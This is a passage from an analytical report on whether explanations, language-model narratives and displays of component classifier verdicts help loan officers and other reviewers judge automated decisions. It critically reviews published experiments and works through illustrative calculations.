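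A bank's classifiers need a value in every field, so the bank can't delete an applicant's income, but it can replace it with the baseline applicant's. If the features have no joint effects, the software can calculate the loan's scores from the merged attributions. Otherwise it has to rerun the whole system. The table counts only changes of verdict, where a score of 0.5 or above means rejection.

| Cited reasons | Score with only these | Sufficient? | Score without these | Necessary? |
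|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and debts | 0.519 | yes | 0.215 | yes |
| Late payments | 0.374 | no | 0.360 | yes |
| Debts | 0.365 | no | 0.369 | yes |
| Income | 0.215 | no | 0.519 | no |

A narrative that gives late payments as the only reason would pass the sign check and the necessity test. But late payments alone wouldn't have led to a rejection, so the narrative should also name the debts.

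Income fails both tests, but it still mattered, because replacing it only in B leads to an acceptance. The test misses this conflict between the classifiers because it replaces the income in all three at once. To detect such conflicts, the software has to repeat the test for each classifier while leaving the inputs to the other two unchanged.

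## Whether explanations help reviewers judge a decision

A report can match the record perfectly without helping a loan officer tell sound rejections from unsound ones. To test whether it helps, researchers have to give reviewers cases with known outcomes and compare their decisions with and without the report.

### Accuracy and reliance

To test whether explanations help, an experiment should show some reviewers only the case file, some the file and the system's verdict, and some the file, the verdict and an explanation. Without the second group, a benefit of the verdict could be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, find this flaw in a study of five anaesthetists, which compared an explained risk prediction with no prediction at all.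 The prediction alone might have helped them just as much. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment with all three groups. Predictions made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy significantly further. The researchers note that without the prediction-only group they would have concluded that explanations help.

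Accuracy can mislead even when the groups are right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that neither trust nor agreement with a system shows whether people rely on it appropriately. For that, researchers have to count how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. An invented example shows why. Officers review 1,000 past applications, and the system's verdict is right for 800 of them:

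| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 560 of 800 (70%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 100 of 200 (50%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Correct final decisions | 660 (66%) | 750 (75%) |

The explanation raises accuracy by nine percentage points, but the officers have not become better at spotting mistakes. In both columns, they accept right verdicts 20 points more often than wrong ones. Their accuracy rises because they accept more verdicts of both kinds, and the system is mostly right. If they had accepted every verdict unread, they would have made 800 correct decisions.

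If the system were right only half the time, the same behaviour would give 60% accuracy with or without the explanation. The rejected loan is close to this case, because 69 of the 140 past borrowers with similar scores repaid. A report that only makes the officer accept more of these rejections would mislead her about as often as it helped.

In most of the experiments in the review, participants decide in steps. Typically, they answer alone, see the advice and answer again, which shows how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. If participants answer only once, after seeing the advice, researchers can't tell a reviewer who followed wrong advice from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

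### The earlier record

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues found no benefit from adding explanations to predictions. A larger meta-analysis in 2024 covered 370 results from 106 experiments on combinations of people and AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. About half of the results involved explanations, and the explanations did not significantly improve decisions, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) note in *Explanations are a Means to an End*.

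Few of these experiments involved professionals doing their own work. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) gave three fraud analysts real purchases from an online retailer to review. The analysts were slowest and most accurate when they saw only the purchase data. Adding the model's risk score made them faster but much less accurate. Explanations from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a tool that explains tree models, recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

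The choice of cases may help explain why the score did harm. The retailer's system automatically approves low-risk purchases and refuses high-risk ones, so analysts mostly review purchases on which the model is unsure. Relying on the score works poorly for those cases. A loan officer who mainly reviews close rejections has the same problem.

Amarasinghe and colleagues, a team that included several of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new purchases. The first study had used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases and counted every error equally. The follow-up restored the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. It also measured errors in money:

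regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

Blocking a legitimate purchase of value v costs (β + δλ)v, where β is the probability of losing the sale, δ is the probability of losing the customer, and λ is the value of the customer's future purchases as a multiple of this one. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs αv, where α also covers fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. If β is 0.5, δ is 0.2, λ is 2 and α is 1.5, blocking an honest customer's 1,000-dollar purchase costs 900 dollars and approving a fraudulent 40-dollar order costs 60 dollars, but each counts as one error in the calculation of accuracy.

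With this measure and 500 decisions per condition, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods helped. The two studies are the most relevant to loan officers, but three analysts is a very small sample, and they may not be typical of reviewers elsewhere.

### Narratives and persuasion

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether narratives written by a language model improve decisions. Each of 320 online participants judged 20 cases, deciding either whether an adult earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for every case. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

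Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Participants followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation. In an exploratory analysis, their acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. This is the pattern in the invented table, except that GPT-4o was right only about 70% of the time, so accepting more of its predictions had less potential to improve accuracy.

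The researchers expected persuasive wording to lower accuracy but found no measurable drop. Persuasive wording may have made it harder for participants to outperform GPT-4o. With the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, 30 to 31% of participants were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 23 to 24% with the two persuasive versions, but this difference could be due to chance.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested narratives about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the narratives and made all 2,730 judgments, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

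In one task, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right in 45.0% of cases without a narrative, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with a placebo (a narrative about a different week). None of these differences in accuracy was significant. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. That may be true, but the differences in confidence are small, and the one between the placebo and no narrative narrowly missed significance.

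Their last experiment is more worrying for decision reports. The researchers corrupted the consumption figures so that they contradicted the season, ran the forecasting model on them, and had the language models write narratives explaining the forecasts. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no narrative, but only 15% when they saw one. With intact data, they correctly called 95.0% of forecasts reliable without a narrative and 98.3% with one. The narratives made the judges more accepting of both good and bad forecasts. Similarly, if someone entered an applicant's monthly income in the annual income field, a fluent narrative could make that figure look like a sensible reason for rejecting the loan.

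### An experiment with parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, explained a system's bias instead of its reasons. They asked 48 laypeople in the US to grant or deny parole, using profiles based on the COMPAS records. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with the AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations, half of which were wrong, and generated the bias figures at random.

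The charts appeared to improve decisions in two ways. Participants' accuracy differed less between racial groups and between the sexes, and a larger share of the people they denied parole had gone on to reoffend. That share, the precision of their denials, rose from 45% without advice to 53% with advice and 63% with the charts.

However, participants made only eight decisions alone, compared with 16 with advice and 32 with the charts. With so few decisions, chance produces large gaps between groups. The last column gives the average gap expected for someone who treats both groups alike and has a 60% chance of being right on each case.

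| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 26.7 points |
| With advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19.2 points |
| With advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 13.7 points |

The number of questions could therefore explain the whole reduction. Daish and colleagues report that the unequal numbers made no significant difference in a simulation run before the study, but that result is hard to reconcile with these figures.

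The average precision of 45% is also puzzling, because the average accuracy was 60%. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who is right more than half the time must have a precision above 50%. Participants who denied nobody may have been counted as having zero precision, and denying nobody would happen most often with only eight decisions.

The charts didn't reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a system uncritically. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without the charts and 56.6% with them, and the difference was not significant. These rates combine right and wrong advice. But because the advice was right exactly half the time, participants would have been more accurate if they had chosen better which advice to follow, and their accuracy stayed at 59 to 60%. Daish and colleagues may have found a way to make people fairer, but establishing that would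 require a test with equal numbers of questions.

### How an explanation could help

Decision theory gives one reason to expect little from explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that an engine computes its explanation from the case and the prediction, so the explanation can't contain anything new about the case. An ideal decision maker who had the complete file and knew how every combination of facts relates to repayment would gain nothing from it, so an explanation can only help people who fail to use the information they already have.

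That describes most people, so the question is how much they miss. Guo and colleagues propose three measures. With accuracy as the goal, they are:

theoretical value = ideal accuracy with the case − accuracy of the best guess without it

complementary value = ideal accuracy with the case − best accuracy achievable from people's unaided decisions

behavioural value = people's accuracy with the explanation − their accuracy without it

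Before testing any explanation, researchers can estimate how much information a case contains about the outcome and how much of it people already use. An explanation can add little if people already use nearly all of that information, and it can't make up for a case that contains little information about the outcome.

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and their unaided judgments captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room for explanations to help. Highlighting the words that LIME considered important raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by eight. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, which most people can already do well without help, and none of the explanations changed accuracy by more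 than two points.

Another condition in the hotel study highlighted random words, which raised accuracy by seven points, with a 95% confidence interval from three to ten. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so much of the benefit of the real highlights may not have come from their content. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully, or makes the system seem more credible.

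The three researchers also reject Fok and Weld's claim, illustrated by the maze example, that an explanation helps only as far as it lets people verify the recommendation. Information can improve a decision even when it doesn't let people verify the recommendation. For example, the officer can't tell from the error rate for similar scores whether this applicant would have repaid, but after seeing it she may give more weight to the payslips and less to the score.

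Fok and Weld's argument remains useful in a weaker form, because verification is one way an explanation can help, and perhaps the most practical one for loans. Officers have evidence that the system lacks, but checking it takes time. Let q be the probability that a check reveals an error that would reverse the decision, L the loss from leaving the decision wrong, and c the cost of the check. The check pays if

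q × L > c

If a wrong decision costs the bank 1,000 euros and comparing the income with a payslip costs five, the check is worthwhile when the chance of finding an error that would change the decision exceeds 0.5%. Checking all twenty facts in a file at the same price would cost 100 euros, so the chance of finding such an error would have to exceed 10%. A report that directs the officer to the one doubtful fact therefore makes checking worthwhile in many more cases.

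### Explanations that readers can check

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit in a task where readers could check the argument. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Some participants also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5 or by an expert, or the AI's estimated probability for each answer option.

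| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Participants with ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so greater acceptance can't explain the improvement. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. A logic question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a careful reader can follow the argument and find the faulty step. Even so, these participants left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

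In another experiment in the series, 100 people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding anything to that answer made no significant difference. With written explanations, participants accepted 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. The explanations for the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been worse, so the result does not establish that explanations help with verbal arguments but not with pictures. The experiments also had only 20 people per condition. The published test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors in the LSAT study are identical, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them.

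*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that readers could check and change. A concept bottleneck model first detects a few named features, called concepts, and then calculates its verdict from them alone. In one study, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In another, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each participant judged ten cases, and the model was correct on eight of them.

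| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Verdict only | 81% | 79% |
| Verdict and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Verdict and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

The concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either study compared with the verdict alone. But when the model was wrong about an email, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its verdict. The published figures imply that both groups accepted about 87% of the correct verdicts, which would mean that the concepts helped participants reject wrong verdicts without rejecting more correct ones. However, the result only just reached significance, and it did not recur in the version with changeable concepts.

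In the bird task, the concepts may have worked more like the explanation in the invented table. When the model was right, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the verdict-only group. The overall averages imply that when the model was wrong, they did no better than the verdict-only group, and perhaps slightly worse.

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on the birds from 83% to 86%, significantly better than with the verdict alone. But excluding inactive participants from only one group undoes the random assignment, because the people who remain may be more attentive. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion didn't raise accuracy on the emails, so self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Self-selection could still explain much of the increase,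 since attention may matter more for unfamiliar birds than for everyday emails.

Similarly, a bank could let its officers change a doubtful fact, such as the disputed late payment, and see how that affects the score.

### Remedies for over-reliance

A common proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's verdict. This is a cognitive forcing function, a technique that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce over-reliance.

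Cohen and colleagues used this procedure with 27 people and the visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer each time. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence, but it did not improve their accuracy.

All of these participants gave their own answer first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so helped. It does suggest that answering first may make people less willing to revise their answers. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, yet their accuracy stayed far below that, often because they kept their wrong answers. The more confident they were at the start, the less likely they were to switch. An officer who has written down "uphold" may likewise find it harder to change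 her mind when the report shows a disputed payment.

Asking the officer to make a provisional judgment from the file before she reads the report still seems worth trying for close decisions. Jesus and colleagues found that analysts were most accurate when they saw only the data, as the officer does for at least part of the review. The bank can also compare her provisional and final judgments to see how often the report changes her mind. The procedure takes longer, so a bank might use it only for those decisions.

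Studies of showing probabilities have had mixed results. In the puzzle experiment, participants who saw them corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, more than twice the share corrected by participants who saw written explanations, but the differences between conditions narrowly missed statistical significance. On the LSAT questions, probabilities didn't improve accuracy. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which information about uncertainty did improve decisions.

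The system can also refer only uncertain cases to a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on their puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if they had used the AI's answer whenever its most probable option was clearly ahead of the next, and the participant's answer otherwise. They calculated this from answers they had already collected, so a new test might well give a lower figure. As with referral by margin, which is the same idea, nobody reviews the system's confident mistakes.

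Warnings about unusual data should be separate from the narrative. Lukassen and colleagues suggest printing them first, because fluent text can make an anomaly seem normal. They did not test this, but a range check on income takes almost no effort, and its result doesn't depend on how well the language model writes.

No remedy has worked consistently so far. Among the experiments they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis count seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no clear effect. The interventions varied widely, so a bank can't use these counts to choose one.

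### From crowd workers to loan officers

Of the 22 experiments in that review, 20 used novices. Whether the results apply to professionals depends on what the novices lacked.

Most participants in these experiments had no evidence beyond what was on the screen. Someone judging an invented parole case can't phone an employer or ask for a bank statement. The experiments therefore don't test the main way a report could help a loan officer, which is by directing her to a fact she can check elsewhere. A report that does this well might help her more than the results suggest.

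Other differences may make explanations less useful to officers than to study participants. A participant who judges 20 cases for a few dollars may read every explanation with some curiosity, while an officer with 30 files a day will soon start skimming. Marusich and colleagues also told participants after each answer whether it was right, which gave them a chance to learn when to distrust the system. An officer gets no such feedback on the rejections she upholds.

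An experienced officer knows which incomes are plausible for a given job, so she may notice errors that a novice would miss. But she may also have accepted the system's decisions so often that she no longer looks for errors.

The finding that explanations have no average benefit probably generalises better than any particular percentage. Studies have found this with students' grades, incomes and visual puzzles, and Amarasinghe and colleagues found the same with professionals and real purchases. The favourable results are harder to apply here, because a logic question has one right answer that follows from the text, whereas a reviewer can't establish from reading whether an applicant would have repaid.

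A bank can reduce this uncertainty by testing its own reports on its own officers. It needs cases with known outcomes, so it has to use past borrowers whom the current system would have rejected. Some officers would get the verdict alone and others the full report. Suppose officers currently overturn 30% of the wrong rejections, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. The usual formula gives the number of wrong rejections needed per condition:

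n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

If 38% of the system's rejections are wrong, the test needs about 930 rejected applications. The same applications can be used in both conditions as long as no officer sees one twice. The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, so a test with only a few officers would need more cases, and its result might still depend on who the officers were.

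## Whether showing the component verdicts helps reviewers

The report on application 4417 shows the loan officer that classifier A would have rejected the loan and that B and C would have accepted it. The hope is that seeing splits like this will make her doubt the decisions most likely to be wrong, so that she catches more errors without overturning more correct decisions.

### What has to hold

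For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The system is wrong more often when its components disagree than when they agree.
2. The officer notices a split and treats it as a reason for doubt.
3. Agreement doesn't reassure her more than it should.
4. Once she is in doubt, she has some way of finding out which verdict is right.

A bank can use past loans to check whether decisions are wrong more often when the classifiers disagree. This was true of the face images that Singh and Pakrashi used, but the majority was still right in nearly two out of three splits, so a reviewer who reversed every split decision would have made more mistakes than one who reversed none. A split is therefore a good reason to check the payslips before considering a reversal.

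How people react to splits is a matter for experiments, and a simple formula helps in reading them. Suppose a new display leads reviewers to overturn an additional share g of the wrong verdicts and an additional share h of the right ones. If the system is right with probability a, the reviewers' accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × g − a × h

If showing the component verdicts makes reviewers equally likely to overturn the system's right and wrong decisions, accuracy improves only when the system is wrong more than half the time.

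### Second opinions on film reviews

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments on showing people a second opinion next to a system's own verdict, which is similar to showing them a component verdict. Online participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. A language model judged every review and was right about 15 of them. The second opinions came from crowd workers who had judged the same reviews earlier without seeing the model's verdicts. The researchers formed three groups of these workers, which had agreed with the model on about 77%, 50% and 30% of the reviews.

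In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some people saw only the model's verdict and others also saw an opinion from one of the groups. Every kind of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. With opinions from the workers who agreed with the model most, participants accepted wrong verdicts less often, by 12.0 percentage points, but rejected right ones more often, by 6.1 points. Because the model was right 75% of the time, these changes imply a loss in accuracy of about 1.6 points (0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1). Lu and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy.

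If people reacted the same way, a second opinion would leave their accuracy unchanged when the model is right 66% of the time and improve it when the model is right less often. The rejection of application 4417 falls below 66%, because nearly half of the past borrowers with similar scores repaid. If officers reacted like these participants, a second opinion would add nearly three percentage points of accuracy on such loans. An experiment on film reviews is weak evidence about loans, but it suggests that additional verdicts are most useful when the decision is close.

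Participants lost confidence in the model whenever the second opinion contradicted it, by about the same amount whether the model was right or wrong. According to Lu and colleagues' regression, a typical participant followed a right verdict 87% of the time without a second opinion and 67% of the time when a worker from the first group disagreed. For a wrong verdict, the figures were 79% and 55%. A second opinion that agreed with the model didn't make participants more likely to follow the model.

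How much attention did a disagreement deserve? The published agreement rates are enough to work this out:

| Workers' agreement with the model | Workers' own accuracy | Model wrong when they agreed | Model wrong when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 52% | 23% | 27% |
| 30% | 42% | 22% | 26% |

The workers in the bottom two rows performed at about chance level or worse, and their disagreement with the model was almost useless for judging whether the model was right. No bank would add such an inaccurate classifier to its ensemble, so only the top row resembles a real component. In that row, disagreement did signal that the model was more likely to be wrong, although the model was still right in most of the disputed cases.

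The participants also worked very fast. The median time for the first experiment was 176 seconds, which is less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words, so hardly anyone can have read the reviews properly. The results therefore mostly describe people who use advice as a shortcut. Lu and colleagues suspect that participants used the level of agreement as a rough gauge of the model's accuracy instead of thinking about each case. An officer with thirty files a day may well do the same, but an officer who opens the file has other evidence to go on.

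The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the stated source of the second opinions matters. The researchers told some participants that the opinions came from another worker and told others that the same opinions came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than among people who saw only the model's verdict. All the opinions came from people, so the experiment tested the effect of the label but not the effect of the kinds of mistakes a second classifier would make.

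In the third experiment, with 336 participants, Lu and colleagues showed the second opinion only to participants who pressed a button. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose, and over-reliance didn't fall significantly. But only 75 people pressed it. The researchers matched the 31 who could request opinions from the high-agreement workers with similar people who had no button. The 31 accepted 47% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for their matches, and didn't reject significantly more of the right ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could be chance. The 44 people who requested opinions from the low-agreement workers became more sceptical of both right and wrong verdicts.

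This is the most encouraging result in the three experiments, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small, self-selected group. The matching covered factors such as age, education and a short reasoning test. It couldn't cover willingness to ask for help when unsure, which is probably what distinguished these people. They asked slightly more often when the model was wrong (51% of the time against 47% in the high-agreement group), so they may have had some sense of which verdicts needed checking.

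### Photographs and specifications of used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showed people verdicts that a system had reached from different parts of its evidence, rather than a second opinion from outside the system. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars before, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each judged 16 listings, for which three car experts had established the right answers.

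GPT-5.1 assessed every listing three times, once from the photographs and the price, once from the specifications and the price, and once from everything together. All participants saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the photo-based and specification-based verdicts. In each of these two conditions, half the participants received a written reason for every verdict they saw, which made four groups of 60.

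| Shown with the overall verdict | Correct decisions | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Part verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Part verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

The group with the most information made the most correct decisions but overturned the fewest of the system's errors. Its accuracy rose because its members agreed more often with the system, which was right 75% of the time. Accepting every verdict unread would have been more accurate than the average of all four groups.

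Explanations raised participants' accuracy, which the paper calls appropriate reliance, by 2.1 points when participants saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points when they also saw the component verdicts. The combined effect was significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025). Participants overturned 40.0% of the wrong verdicts without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain didn't come from better detection of errors.

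Showing the component verdicts added 1.4 points without explanations and 3.0 with explanations, which was not significant (p = 0.074). But participants who saw the component verdicts overturned fewer of the wrong verdicts, 35.8% compared with 41.9% for those who didn't.

Nearly all of the effect came from listings on which the two parts agreed:

| | Parts agree, verdicts hidden | Parts agree, verdicts shown | Parts disagree, verdicts hidden | Parts disagree, verdicts shown |
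|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong verdicts overturned | 37.5% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Showing the component verdicts made people follow the system more when the components agreed and had no effect when they disagreed, although Mishra and colleagues had predicted that the display would help most during disagreement. With the film reviews, only disagreement had an effect. The layout may be part of the reason. With two possible verdicts, the overall verdict always matches one of two conflicting components, so participants saw two labels for one verdict and one for the other. They could easily have read this as a two-to-one majority for the system's verdict.

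Participants may also have thought the conflicts were unimportant. The photo-based verdict tended towards "reasonable", so a participant might have attributed a disagreement to flattering pictures. The explanations couldn't help anyone resolve the disagreement, because each part's explanation used only its own evidence and the researchers had told GPT-5.1 to avoid wording in the overall explanation that would reveal a conflict.

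### Agreement that carried no information

The researchers chose the listings so that the system was correct on 75% of them, both when its parts agreed and when they disagreed. Any change in behaviour must therefore come from the display and not from a difference in the system's accuracy. Earlier studies had not separated these two causes.

It also removes the main reason for showing a split. Participants in this experiment were sensible to ignore conflicts, because errors were no more likely when the classifiers disagreed, but they were wrong to trust a decision more when the classifiers agreed. If a bank's unanimous decisions really are more reliable, the same increase in trust might be justified.

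An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a system makes 600 unanimous decisions, of which 10% are wrong, and 400 divided ones, of which 40% are wrong. An officer accepts 80% of each kind at random and ends up with 668 correct decisions. If she instead accepts 90% of the unanimous decisions and 65% of the divided ones, she accepts the same number in total but gets 704 right. She hasn't become any better at recognising an error within either group. She has only moved her doubt to where errors are more common, and the used-car experiment made that impossible. (Accepting everything would give 780, so random doubt is a bad policy either way. Her doubt has to lead to a check.)

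The formula can roughly estimate what the used-car display might do in such a system. Seeing agreement led participants to accept 9.2 percentage points more of the right verdicts and overturn 12.5 points fewer of the wrong ones. If the system is right 75% of the time, these reactions would raise the share of correct final decisions by 3.8 points. If unanimous verdicts were right 90% of the time, the increase would be 7.0 points, but the bank's reviewers would still miss a third of the unanimous errors they had been correcting.

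Participants overturned 46.5% of the wrong verdicts when the components disagreed and 31.2% when the components agreed. Mishra and colleagues suggest that disagreement might have held a useful signal that participants failed to use. This seems doubtful, because the difference also appeared among people who couldn't see the component verdicts, and it depends on eight wrongly judged listings of each kind. The simplest explanation is that the eight on which the components disagreed happened to be easier.

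Two other features of the study limit the comparison with a bank. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not learn how informative a conflict between verdicts was. And GPT-5.1 reached the overall verdict in a separate assessment instead of combining the other two verdicts, so those two were not components in the way that A, B and C are. Participants who said they knew more about used-car prices did overturn more of the wrong verdicts, which gives some hope for loan officers.

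### A thesis at the opposite extreme

Elahi's (2023) doctoral thesis at Brunel University London, *A User-Centric Exploration of Transparency, Explanations, and Trust*, compared a single model with an ensemble whose components people could see. Thirty-five participants used lists of attributes to judge how acceptable 16 cars were. After giving each answer, they saw a prediction and could change their answer. The predictions came from one model for half the cars and from an ensemble of five different classifiers for the other half. Elahi chose the predictions so that half were wrong, far more than in normal use.

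When the single model was wrong, participants switched to its answer in 47 of 140 responses, compared with 27 of 140 when the ensemble was wrong. This is consistent with the idea that seeing models disagree helps protect people from errors, and Elahi concludes that the ensemble produced more appropriate trust.

But the five classifiers all agreed on every correct prediction and split on every wrong one. The thesis reports that nobody followed a wrong prediction when all five agreed, though there were no such predictions to follow. There were also no correct predictions on which the classifiers split, so the experiment could not show whether a split makes people reject good advice as readily as bad, as it did with the film reviews.

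The figures 47 and 27 each come from only four cars, and the two sets of cars were different, so one set may have been harder to judge. The statistical test also treats all the responses as independent, although each participant gave several.

The thesis's other measures are even harder to interpret. Elahi counts participants as complying only if they changed their answer, so someone who was right from the start and stayed right counts as not complying. That may explain the odd finding that participants "undercomplied" in 79 of 140 responses when five classifiers correctly agreed. Elahi describes undercompliance as rejecting advice that people should have accepted, yet reports 66 cases of it among predictions that were all wrong. The scoring must have measured something else there, perhaps whether the participant's own answer was right.

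### Panels of decision trees

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used actual components of an ensemble. They showed participants one, three or five decision trees from a random forest, presented as separate AI advisers. Each tree was correct on exactly 70% of the test cases, and a language model turned its three strongest reasons into a short explanation. In the main experiment, 260 participants each judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the advice.

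Three advisers worked better than one for two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for incomes, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. The difference for reoffending was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

This doesn't show that a bank should display its component verdicts. A majority of three trees can be more accurate than one tree, and if their errors were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time. Participants may have benefited from the more accurate majority verdict rather than from seeing each tree's verdict. The experiment would have needed a group that saw only the majority verdict to distinguish these explanations.

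The study provides more evidence about how people respond when advisers disagree. Its table gives the average share of cases in which participants in the three-adviser groups switched to the majority's answer after first giving a different one.

| Task | Right majority, unanimous | Right majority, divided | Wrong majority, unanimous | Wrong majority, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
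| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

People switched to the majority verdict roughly twice as often when it was unanimous as when it was divided, whether the majority was right or wrong. They could not tell which particular verdicts were wrong, and within a column pair they switched to wrong majorities about as often as to right ones. They still benefited from the advice overall, as in the invented example with 1,000 decisions, because unanimous majorities were right more often than divided ones.

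When one of five advisers disagreed with the rest, participants switched to the majority less often in two of the tasks. The rate fell from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating. Participants were still more accurate after seeing four-to-one advice than before, but not after seeing three-to-two advice, when they were also less confident than at the start about incomes and reoffending. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information. Another explanation may be that a three-to-two majority is seldom much better than the participant's own guess, so there was little to gain from it however clearly it was presented.

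For another 88 participants, the researchers gave the three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone. This didn't significantly change accuracy or reliance, so a bank has no reason to present its classifiers this way.

### Three ways to present a conflict

Mishra and colleagues end with three proposals, none of which they tested. A system could show the component verdicts only when they conflict, indicate what a conflict means for the system's reliability, and explain the conflict instead of presenting the case for each component's verdict separately.

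Showing verdicts only when they conflict would avoid the false reassurance that visible agreement created in the used-car experiment. But showing conflicts had no effect in that experiment, so this change alone would leave only the display that didn't influence people. It would also hide agreement in systems where agreement is informative. And agreement wouldn't stay hidden for long, because officers who know the rule will soon take a missing conflict notice to mean that all the classifiers agree.

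A bank can avoid this by always printing the field but changing what it shows. When the classifiers agree, the report could replace the row of matching verdicts with how often such decisions have been wrong, for example "Of 100 past borrowers with a unanimous rejection, 30 repaid." The officer would then learn how reliable the agreement is without seeing three separate votes, which might persuade her more than they should.

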